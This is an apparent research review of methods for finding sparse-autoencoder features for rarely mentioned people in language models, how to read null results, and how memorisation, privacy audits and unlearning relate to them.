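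OLMo-7B would be good for testing how few mentions a model needs to retain something about an entity, because it was trained on Dolma, a public corpus. Researchers could train a probe to separate Jung and Gonen's invented names from real names that occur between one and 15 times in the corpus. If the probe could also separate names it wasn't trained on, OLMo-7B might have retained something from a handful of mentions. The two lists would need to be matched carefully, however, because human raters found the invented names of events, works and places less specific than real ones, and the probe could learn that difference instead.

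## Ways to search for a rare entity's feature

A general dictionary trained on web text is unlikely to have a latent for an obscure person. Researchers can make the dictionary larger, train it on more relevant text, or change how it learns from rare examples. They can also calculate a direction from labelled passages, without a dictionary.

### A larger dictionary

A larger dictionary requires no new method, but the compute needed to train it grows quickly with its size. If the 1/N rule holds and a latent needs 1,000 examples of a name to learn it, a dictionary with N alive latents needs about 1,000N tokens of training text, because the rarest names it can cover occur once every N tokens. The compute per token is roughly proportional to N, since the encoder compares each activation with every latent. Total compute therefore grows as N², so a dictionary ten times as large takes a hundred times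 as much compute to train. A dictionary that covers names occurring once per billion tokens would need about a trillion tokens of training text.

Performance on standard tests also improves slowly as dictionaries grow. Vafaii and colleagues trained two common types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and used single latents to classify texts in 113 tasks. Increasing the dictionary size from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. These tasks don't test for rare entities, so the larger dictionaries may still cover more names.

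A more accurate reconstruction also does not guarantee better coverage. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

### Dictionaries for one domain

Training on text from a single domain makes its rare concepts more frequent without adding latents. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, call the result a specialised SAE. For physics, they made one in three steps:

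1. They took a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers.
2. They used the seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages.
3. They fine-tuned a general SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2B, for 1,000 steps on the retrieved text.

This took less than 12 hours on four A6000 GPUs. To compare retrieval methods, the team replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics text. Dense retrieval, which compares embeddings of whole passages, worked better than BM25, which matches words. BM25 did especially badly when the test text had a different format from the seed. It helped slightly to re-rank passages by whether training on them would also lower the loss on the seed. Fine-tuning on the whole corpus gave the worst results.

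The team also listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. The specialised SAE's lists included more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from an SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus. But this test measures which tokens a latent makes more probable, not what activates it. Each entry is also a single token, so a name that spans several tokens can't appear whole.

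Even within a domain, the usual loss favours common concepts because it averages over all examples. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss:

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ) )

Here N is the number of examples in a batch, Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on example i, and t sets the tilt. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. When t is large, it approaches the highest loss in the batch. Suppose that 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one example, which mentions an obscure physicist, has a loss of 3. That example's gradient has a weight of 1% in the ordinary average, 7% with t = 1, and over 99% with t = 5.

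The tilt favours examples that the SAE reconstructs badly, which may be garbled text rather than rare names. In a small test with 64 latents, it reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAE, it also produced latents that respond to a wider range of text. Automatic explanations of these latents were more accurate, but researchers looking for one person need narrower latents.

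Muhamed and colleagues also used specialised SAEs to correct a biased classifier. They had trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it had largely learned to detect gender. After they removed latents related to gender, accuracy for the group it classified worst was 76% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the specialised one. Retraining the classifier raised these figures to 89% and 89.5%, nearly closing the gap. When they kept only an eighth of the latents, the gap before retraining was much larger (48.6% with the general SAE and 78.8% with the specialised one), which suggests that specialisation helps most when a dictionary is too small.

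Gender and nursing are common concepts, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare names. Tests of this kind can also be unreliable. Chanin (2026) concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should not use SAEBench's test of removing spurious correlations to evaluate SAEs.

Fine-tuning a general SAE on one domain can make it worse on other text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the general SAE unchanged and training a second, small SAE to predict its error on text from the domain. If x̂ is the general SAE's reconstruction of an activation x, the small SAE predicts x − x̂, and they add this prediction to x̂.

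The team trained each small SAE on a billion tokens. Each had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. The table shows the explained variance for Qwen2.5-7B after adaptation to United Nations debates.

| Method | General web text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE alone | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| With a small SAE for the error | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| With 1,024 new latents trained inside the general SAE | 71.6% | 77.4% |
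| General SAE fully fine-tuned | 51.5% | 85.0% |

Full fine-tuning explained the debates best but lost much of its ability to reconstruct general text, which may not matter for a search within one domain. The small SAE also produced latents that were less similar to existing ones than the alternatives did, so its latents are more likely to represent something new. Explained variance rose most for Russian text, from 45.5% to 72.5%.

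O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, instead trained new SAEs entirely on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more variance than Google's general SAEs for Gemma 2 with the same number of latents, and one latent responded to infectious mononucleosis. They conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their reconstruction results don't establish this, because explained variance, like the training loss, gives little weight to a concept that appears in only a few passages.

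Another option is to add extra text from the entity's domain to the SAE's general training data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes a preliminary note on this kind of oversampling. Suppose a name occurs once per billion tokens and only in botany texts, which make up a thousandth of the corpus. If botany made up 10% of the SAE's training data, the name would occur 100 times per billion tokens, and the 1/N rule would require about 10 million alive latents instead of a billion.

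For the most obscure people, text about a domain is still too general. A botanist might be mentioned only 12 times in a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. If a specialised set of 13.9 million tokens included all 12 mentions, her name would be almost 300,000 times more frequent, at about 860 mentions per billion tokens. But a dictionary with 16,384 latents has a threshold of about 61,000 per billion, so she would need around 850 mentions in the set. That is about 70 times more than she has, a large gap even though the rule may not hold exactly for such narrow text.

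Researchers could write hundreds of new sentences containing a rarely mentioned person's name and add them to the SAE's training set. The SAE might then learn a latent for the name only because the model represents the words it is reading, and it might do the same for an invented name. To check this, researchers should add an equal number of sentences about several invented people to the same training set.

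### Training that compensates for rarity

Researchers can also get more learning from each example instead of adding examples. Ordinary gradients are proportional to a feature's frequency p, so latents for rare features learn slowly. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues introduced BeFOND, a method based on natural gradients. A natural gradient divides each update by the amount of information the data provide about the parameter. For an isolated feature, this amount is also proportional to p, so p cancels. With learning rate η and training time t, the error in the latent's direction then shrinks as e^(−ηt) instead of e^(−ηpt). The cancellation is exact only if the method's estimates of how often latents are active, individually and together, match the batch.

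BeFOND also estimates which latents are active without an encoder. It starts with a guess and revises it over several steps, during which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. An ordinary encoder calculates each latent's activity from a single projection of the activation, so it can't fully account for the parts of the activation that other latents already represent.

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. The benchmark builds each activation by summing some of 16,384 fixed directions in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many can occur only when a more general one is present. The table gives F1 for the rarest quarter of features. The "tuned" versions include measures against dead latents and other changes to training.

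| Method | F1 on rare features | Dead latents | F1 when tuned | Dead latents when tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 8,092 | 0.729 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 1,672 | 0.585 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 5,159 | 0.846 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.824 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. Matryoshka also trains smaller parts of the dictionary to work alone. Matching pursuit chooses active latents one at a time. BeFOND scored highest, but tuning standard SAEs closed much of the gap, so their poor scores partly reflect how researchers usually train them.

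Finding the benchmark's features is also much easier than finding a feature for an obscure person. Even the benchmark's rarest features have a base probability of 5 in 10,000, or 500,000 per billion tokens, about nine times the rate at which the OLMo-2 corpus mentions France. Each would occur about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples, whereas a name that occurs once per billion tokens would probably not occur at all, in which case dividing by frequency can't help.

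Unlike real dictionaries, the ones in the table also had a latent for every feature. *SynthSAEBench* recommends only 4,096 latents for this reason, and Chanin assumes that SAEs of that size learn roughly the first 4,096 features. Even a perfect dictionary of that size would leave out three quarters of the benchmark's features. The benchmark also assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail on a real model. A method that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model.

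On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND did better than the other methods after training on only 50 million tokens. With 524,288 latents, it scored an average of 0.827 for changing one attribute without affecting others. Google's dictionary of the same size, trained on 8 billion tokens, scored 0.756. Needing fewer tokens could help with small collections of text about one domain, although BeFOND's repeated inference steps require more compute per token. Neither this test nor the classification tasks measure coverage of rare entities.

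### Directions from labelled examples

Researchers who already know which person they are looking for can calculate a direction without a dictionary. The difference of means compares passages about that person with control passages:

w = mean of x over the person's passages − mean of x over the controls

The score w·x should then be higher for the person than for the controls. A linear probe instead fits w and a constant to predict the labels as accurately as possible. When labels are available, such methods have an advantage over dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* cites earlier work in which SAEs did worse than logistic-regression probes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* proposes supervised dictionaries, built from known concepts, as a standard for judging SAEs.

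The drawback of probes is that they can find a direction for almost any label. In d dimensions, a linear probe can separate any d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, a probe could perfectly separate 200 passages labelled by coin toss. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on new passages, so researchers have to test a probe on contexts it wasn't trained on.

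A probe can also learn the wrong property. Muhamed and colleagues tested their uncorrected classifier on professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time but the profession only 62% of the time. Held-out passages that contained only male professors and female nurses would not have revealed this.

A probe for an obscure botanist can work well on new sentences just by detecting the tokens of her name, and a probe for an invented person would work equally well. A better test is whether the probe also responds to passages that describe her without naming her. Another is to add the probe's direction to the model's activations and check whether the model produces facts about her.

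Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, developed a method that suits such tests. Concept Lens works in two stages:

1. An existing tool called J-lens ranks the single tokens that an activation makes the model likely to produce. The model completes promising tokens into phrases, so "black" can lead to "black hole".
2. The model reads each phrase in a fixed prompt that continues with an unrelated sentence about France. The activations on that sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector for the phrase, which the researchers compare with the original activation.

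The second stage is useful for names because it turns several tokens into one vector. To test it, Gong and colleagues split 500 words into fragments, such as "air" and "port". The vector it produced from the fragments was closest to the original word's vector 98–99.8% of the time, compared with at most 67% for the fragments' own vectors or their average.

They then gave five models 2,400 prompts that refer to a concept only indirectly. Concept Lens ranked the right concept among the top ten for 37% of prompts with J-lens and 54.5% with a related tool, R-lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates, the share rose to 80–99%, depending on the model and tool. Swapping one concept's vector for another's also shifted the models' answers as expected.

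A researcher looking for a particular botanist's feature can skip the first stage, since the botanist's name is the candidate. But Concept Lens would produce a vector for an invented botanist just as easily, so the researcher must compare the real botanist's vector with those for invented names to tell whether it contains anything the model learned in training.

### A search protocol for one obscure person

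The following protocol applies these tests to a botanist mentioned 12 times in an OLMo-2 model's training corpus. The numbers are examples, and researchers should set their own before looking at any results.

1. *Mentions.* Find every mention of her in the corpus, including under initials or a former surname, and check that no better-known person shares her name. Collect six facts from these texts that her name doesn't suggest, such as her birthplace and a plant she described.
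2. *Controls.* Make up 99 names that match hers in language, gender and number of tokens, and check that none occurs in the corpus. Add 20 famous botanists, and ten people each with about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mentions.
3. *Contexts.* Write 40 sentences that fit any of these people, such as "We talked about [name] over lunch". Use 20 to select candidates and keep the other 20 for testing. Write ten descriptions of the botanist that don't mention her name.
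4. *Layers and positions.* Record activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, at the last token of the name and at the token after it. The later token is useful because a model may not have combined a rare name by its last token.
5. *Candidates.* For each name, calculate the difference of means from all the other names, and select the latent that best distinguishes it from them. One could add neurons by using the stability score.

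The researchers calculate three scores for each name on the held-out material. The latent score is the selected latent's average activity on that name's sentences, minus its highest average for any other name. The description score measures how well the name's direction matches the activations at the end of the ten descriptions. For the causal score, they put a placeholder in questions about the botanist's six facts, add the name's direction at the placeholder, and measure how much more probable the right answers become relative to plausible wrong ones.

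The researchers run the same procedure on the invented names, using the botanist's descriptions and facts. If they pick the botanist's best result from several layers, positions or injection strengths, they must do the same for each invented name. Otherwise the comparison would unfairly favor the botanist.

She passes a test only if her score is higher than those of all 99 invented names. If the model treated her name like an invented one, she would have a 1% chance of passing each test, and at most a 3% chance of passing at least one of the three. The description and causal scores are more informative, since an SAE might have a latent for an unusual combination of tokens.

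The researchers also need to check that a latent is specific to the botanist. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that less than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activity is strong enough for that label to fit, and that the latent is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. The researchers should therefore look at weak as well as strong activations. They could require the latent to stay inactive on a million tokens of general text, which would suggest that it is active on fewer than about three tokens per million. The botanist's name occurs far less often than that, so they should also test the latent on text about her colleagues and about real people who share her surname.

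The 20 famous botanists show whether the procedure works at all. Each is tested with their own facts and descriptions against the same 99 invented names, and at least 16 should pass the causal test. The people with 100 to 10,000 mentions show how quickly the pass rate falls with frequency. With 150 names and 40 sentences, the model processes only 6,000 short sentences, plus the descriptions and questions, so the search takes very little compute compared with training a new dictionary.

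## What a failed search says about memorisation

If the search finds no latent for the botanist, the cause could lie anywhere from the model's training text to the search itself. It is possible that the model stored no information about her, but that is only one possibility.

### Explanations for a null result

A null result here means a search found no latent specific to the entity. The table lists the possible explanations, starting with the language model's training and ending with the search.

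| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned nothing about her | Give it passages that break off just before a fact about her, and give the same passages to a model trained without them | Both models find the right answer equally probable |
| It recognises her name but stores no facts | Compare its familiarity signal for her name with the signal for invented names, then run the passage test | Her name looks familiar, but the model fails the passage test |
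| It stores facts that it can't readily recall | Ask about the same facts with and without the passages | It succeeds only with the passages |
| It represents her in another layer, at another token or as a combination of features | Train probes at several layers and tokens, with invented names as controls | A probe identifies her where the search did not look, or from several shared features together |
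| The dictionary had too few latents or too few examples of her | Calculate a direction for her from labelled sentences, and look for it in the SAE's reconstructions | The direction identifies her in the activations but not in the reconstructions |
| The search missed an existing latent | Check every latent on new sentences, including weakly active ones | One latent responds to her and to nobody else |

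The model may recall facts about the botanist poorly, and the dictionary may also be too small to include a feature for her.

The passage test is the encoding test of Calderon and colleagues, who found that frontier models store many facts they can't directly recall. The test rarely misses a fact that a model can produce without help. Across all their models, fewer than 0.5% of facts failed the encoding test but counted as known without thinking. It is harder to establish how often the test misses facts that a model stores but can't produce, because no independent list of such facts exists.

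The reconstruction test needs a direction w that separates sentences about the botanist from sentences about other people. Researchers calculate w·x for the original activations x and w·x̂ for the SAE's reconstructions x̂. If only w·x separates the sentences, the SAE has lost the information. If w·x̂ separates them too, some latents carry the information, alone or together.

When the dictionary has failed to capture the model's direction for a person, retraining it with more latents, or with more text about that person, can show whether it had too few latents or too little text.

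### How much a null result should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should lower the probability that a model knows an entity, meaning that it has stored at least one fact about it. Let p be the probability of this before the search, and let m be the miss rate, the share of known entities for which the search finds no latent. If an unknown entity never has a latent, then

P(known | no latent) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

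Suppose p is 50%. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 40% of London boroughs had no latent. With that miss rate, a null result lowers the probability that the model knows the entity to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. For an entity far below the dictionary's frequency threshold, the miss rate might be 98%, and the probability would stay near 49%. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table.

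| Miss rate | Probability after a null, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 40% | 29% | 78% |
| 80% | 44% | 88% |
| 98% | 49% | 90% |

A null result is informative only if the search would probably have found the entity had the model known it. The prior probability that the model knows the entity also matters. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs, so a prior of 50% would be far too low for them. With a prior of 99% and a search that misses 40% of known entities, a null result lowers the probability only to 97.5%.

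Researchers can't take the miss rate from another study, because it depends on the dictionary as well as on the entity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates this with artificial data in which all 3,200 features exist by construction. With realistic, uneven frequencies, three types of SAE missed 91–93% of the features, while a TopK SAE missed 57%. A null result would lower a 50% prior to about 48% for the first three types and 36% for TopK. The miss rates for rare features were higher than these averages, because all four types found almost only the most frequent features.

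Researchers could better estimate the miss rate by running the same search on 20 people who resemble the botanist, with about 12 mentions each, and for whom the model passes the passage test. If the search finds nothing for any of them, the 95% upper limit for its success rate is 14%, so the miss rate is probably at least 86%. The botanist's null result would then lower a 50% prior to no less than 46%.

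Repeating the search in other dictionaries helps only if they miss different entities. If two independent searches each miss 40% of known entities, both will miss 16% of them, so two null results would lower a 50% prior that the model knows an entity to 14%. But dictionaries tend to miss the same rare entities, so a second null result usually adds much less.

### Repetition and verbatim memorisation

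The calculation above concerns facts about an entity, not verbatim memorisation of passages. Researchers can test for verbatim memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest.

Repetition strongly affects memorisation. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Hubble* by training pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw ordinary web text. The other saw the same text plus book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each repeated up to 256 times. The team chose the number of copies at random, so differences in memorisation come from repetition and not from some passages being easier to memorise.

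More copies led to stronger memorisation, but the same number had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion, and the larger models needed fewer copies. The final 1-billion-parameter model did not memorise the texts when the team inserted them only in the first quarter of training. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies throughout.

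The training objective can also change the effect of repetition. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with the Goldfish loss, which leaves out some tokens of each text so that the model is never trained to predict the whole passage. After up to 128 exposures, the models' output resembled the inserted texts no more than it resembled unrelated books. The report also found weak signs that texts from earlier in training left a stronger trace, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found. A count of mentions alone therefore can't show whether a model has memorised a passage.

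Models seem to memorise some passages from very few copies. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of passages that the open Pythia models have memorised, meaning that a model given 32 tokens produces the next 32 exactly. "Recited" passages occur more than five times in the training data, and "recollected" ones at most five times.

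To see why the rarer passages survive, the team measured how training updates affect the loss on each passage:

change in loss = −‖g‖ ‖u‖ cos(g, u)

Here u is the vector that an update subtracts from the parameters, and g is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step. The update makes the passage more probable if the cosine between u and g is positive, and makes the model partly forget the passage if it is negative.

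In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from training on a passage itself had an average cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. Updates from other text had a negative cosine for recited passages and a near-zero cosine for recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training keeps overwriting recited passages, so the model must train on further copies to restore them, while other updates mostly do not interfere with recollected passages.

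This doesn't show how often a model memorises a rare passage, because the team chose passages that the final model could recite. Another result suggests that some of these passages are easy to predict. The loss on recollected passages fell below that of the comparison group within the first 1% of training. If a passage has five copies spread evenly over training, there is only about a 5% chance that the model has trained on any of them by then. Most of the early difference must therefore come from the wording of the passages or from similar texts.

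### Where models store memorised passages

Searches for where models store memorised passages have given mixed results. Eichin and colleagues ranked parameters by how much they contributed to memorisation and set the top ones to zero. Zeroing a tiny fraction of a 1-billion-parameter model's parameters stopped it from reciting any of the sampled passages and raised the loss on other passages by less than 0.1. In models of up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

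One head can hardly contain all the passages. It more likely performs a step that every recitation needs, such as matching the current text to earlier text. By the team's measure, the model learned individual passages across all its layers, with peaks in the lower layers and especially in their MLP blocks. An intervention can therefore stop a model from reciting a passage without removing it from the model's parameters.

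Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions in the weights instead of single parameters. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Each memorised passage depends on a few directions, but these differ between passages. When curvature is averaged over many texts, the directions that matter for only a few passages therefore look flat, while those that matter for many texts remain curved.

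For each MLP weight matrix, they calculated the covariance of the input activations and the covariance of the output gradients. Pairing an eigenvector from one covariance matrix with an eigenvector from the other gives a weight direction, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature in that direction. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the most curved directions, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

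The edit reduced exact recitation of training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Exact recitation of historical quotations, which the team had not used to choose the edit, fell to 16.1%. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
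| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for company CEOs but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. The team ordered the relations by how linearly an earlier OLMo model represents them, which is only a rough guide to frequency. Still, the results suggest that rare facts and memorised passages both depend on weight directions that the model uses for few other texts. An SAE is trained to find directions in activations, so it would not necessarily reveal these weight directions.

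The two studies use different models and measures, and they point to different layers. Other work also suggests that memorised text has no single location. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) cites tests in which removing the neurons found for one sequence often affected the memorisation of others. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a memorised paragraph is spread across many "triggers", groups of tokens in the prompt that help the model produce particular later tokens. The model fills in the rest with its general knowledge of language.

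### A stored passage without a feature for the person

A model can recite a passage just by predicting each token from the ones before it. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, give the example "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Any good language model will predict "is" after "phone number", but it needs to have seen this sentence or one like it to predict the digits.

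They measure this by comparing the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text:

ωₜ = log p(xₜ) − log p_ref(xₜ)

Both probabilities are for token xₜ given the preceding text. If the reference model gives the first group of digits a probability of 0.1% and the tested model gives it 90%, ω is about 6.8. For the word "is", ω is near zero. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30–89% of the positive total, which means a few tokens provided much of the evidence of memorisation.

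A search that reads activations at the end of "Alice" could miss the memorised part, which comes later in the sentence. The model may not even need a specific representation of Alice. If the passage has an unusual opening, that wording may be enough to trigger the number.

In *Hubble*, when 100 billion training tokens included 16 copies of an invented person's biography, someone who knew the rest of the biography could use the 8-billion-parameter model to infer the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy. Someone who knew only the name was much less successful. The model had evidently stored the details, but retrieving them depended heavily on the biography's wording.

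Varied wording can strengthen the link to the name. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, the larger of these models did better than the original when given only the name. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models often learn facts without memorising any training document that contains them. So a person who appears 50 times in varied articles may be more likely to have a latent than one who appears 50 times in copies of the same page, although no study seems to have tested this.

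A model can also know facts for which it has no good linear map, as Merullo and colleagues found for stars and their constellations in their co-occurrence study.

### A latent without stored facts

Finding a latent that responds to a name doesn't show that the model has stored facts about the person either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random parameters. One version was an untrained model, which can't have stored any facts. In other versions, they replaced trained parameters with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each weight matrix, and one of these kept the trained token vectors.

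For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to, then used the explanation to judge which tokens in new examples activate it. In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. Their accuracy was close to chance in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that tokens had no consistent representation.

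The control helps explain the result because even a random model gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, and an SAE can learn a direction for that vector. Most latents for the random models responded to only one or a few tokens. A single-token name such as "London" could therefore have a clean latent even in a model that has never learned what London is.

In later layers, the latents of SAEs for trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those for random models still responded to only a few. So a latent that responds to a person's name, nickname and description is much better evidence of learning than one that responds only to the last token of the surname. A simple control is to run the same search on a randomised copy of the model and count how many names on the list still have a latent.

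Bayes' rule also applies to positive results. Suppose the search wrongly finds a latent for 1% of entities the model doesn't know. If it finds one for 60% of known entities, a match raises the probability that the model knows an entity from 50% to 98%, but only to 67% if it finds one for 2% of known entities. For very rare entities, even a low rate of false matches makes a positive result unreliable.

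*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixed or constrained parts of SAEs at random values and trained the rest on the activations of ordinary language models. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Editing a latent can therefore change a model's answer about a city even if the model doesn't use the latent's direction as a unit. A successful edit is evidence that the activations contain information about the city, but it doesn't show that the search found the city's feature.

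### Privacy audits

An auditor who wants to know whether a model could reveal a private person's details should not rely on a search for latents. A typical private person appears so rarely in the training text that finding no latent would hardly change the auditor's estimate. Testing the model's outputs is more direct, because disclosure is the harm the audit is about.

Behavioural tests can also miss stored content. Wei and colleagues describe their own tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised, and several of their results show why:

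- *Exact reproduction misses weak memorisation.* For Wikipedia passages with four copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss than for unseen passages. Exact reproduction showed a difference only from 16 copies.
- *The direction of the question matters.* The models could hardly choose the right description of a chat user from the username. When the team reversed the question for chats with 64 copies, the best result was 34% correct with ten usernames to choose from.
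- *One successful or failed question says little about the next.* Models memorised occupations, email addresses and identification numbers to different degrees, even when these came from the same biography.

Small technical differences can also change the result. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the same models. A single wrong token fails an exact test, and the models still predicted nearly all of the tokens correctly, so the team attributes the failures to small numerical differences in hardware and software.

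Membership inference, another kind of audit, tests whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. The table shows how well the best of four methods distinguished inserted texts from unseen ones in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
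|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Passages from unpopular books | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The audit is reliable only for texts with many copies. For a biography that appears on a single web page, it is almost as uninformative as a search for a latent, so a negative result is little evidence that the model has not memorised the text.

Extraction tests can also produce false positives. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites earlier work in which models completed texts word for word without having seen exact copies. To repeat the experiment, its team took 1,000 sequences that a partly trained OLMo-2 model could complete, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. Many of the sequences that the first model could complete were software licences, which exist in many similar versions. A phone number is much harder to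 reconstruct from similar text, so an auditor should give more weight to details that nobody could guess.

Comparing the real phone number with made-up ones makes the test more sensitive and limits the effect of guessing. The auditor can give the model the text before the number and compare its probability for the real number with its probabilities for 999 made-up numbers of the same form. If the model has learned nothing about the real number, that number has a 1% chance of ranking among the top ten. This comparison can detect memorisation even when the model would never produce the number in normal use.

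Developers can also measure how much their audit misses. Before training, they could add biographies of invented people to the training data in one, four and 16 copies, as Wei and colleagues did, and later audit the model for all of them. If the audit detects only 5% of the biographies that appeared once, a negative result for a real person mentioned once should provide little reassurance.

### Unlearning

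Unlearning methods try to remove particular content from a finished model without retraining it. Someone might request this under a privacy law such as the EU's GDPR, which gives people a right to have personal data erased. *ParaPO* (2025) points out that models distribute sensitive information across their parameters, which makes targeted removal harder. Removal might be simple if a model had one latent or neuron for each person.

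Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on their largest model. They targeted half of the biographies and book passages with 256 copies and tried to preserve the other half. No method reduced memorisation of the targets to the level of a model that had never seen them while leaving the rest intact, and all three damaged the texts that the model was supposed to keep. Removing one person's biography may therefore affect what a model can say about others with similar biographies.

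The opposite problem is that a method may remove only the texts it targets. BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual MLP parameters to switch off, reduced OLMo-2 7B's recitation of training passages to 6%. Recitation of the historical quotations, which it did not target, was still 60%, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues. That edit removes memorised text more broadly, but it also weakens factual recall and arithmetic, so it is poorly suited to deleting information about one person.

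Another approach leaves the parameters unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use a probe to detect activations associated with memorised text and change them only when the probe's output exceeds a threshold. This can suppress recitation with little downside while the developer controls the system. But the memorised content remains in the parameters, and anyone with a copy of the model could switch the intervention off.

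Deleting a person's latent from the model's activations has the same limitation. The model may stop answering questions that use the name but still reproduce a memorised passage when prompted with other wording. To check whether unlearning worked, a developer should test the model with the original passages, paraphrases and questions that omit the name. The developer should also compare the model's probabilities for the deleted details with those of a model that was never trained on them.
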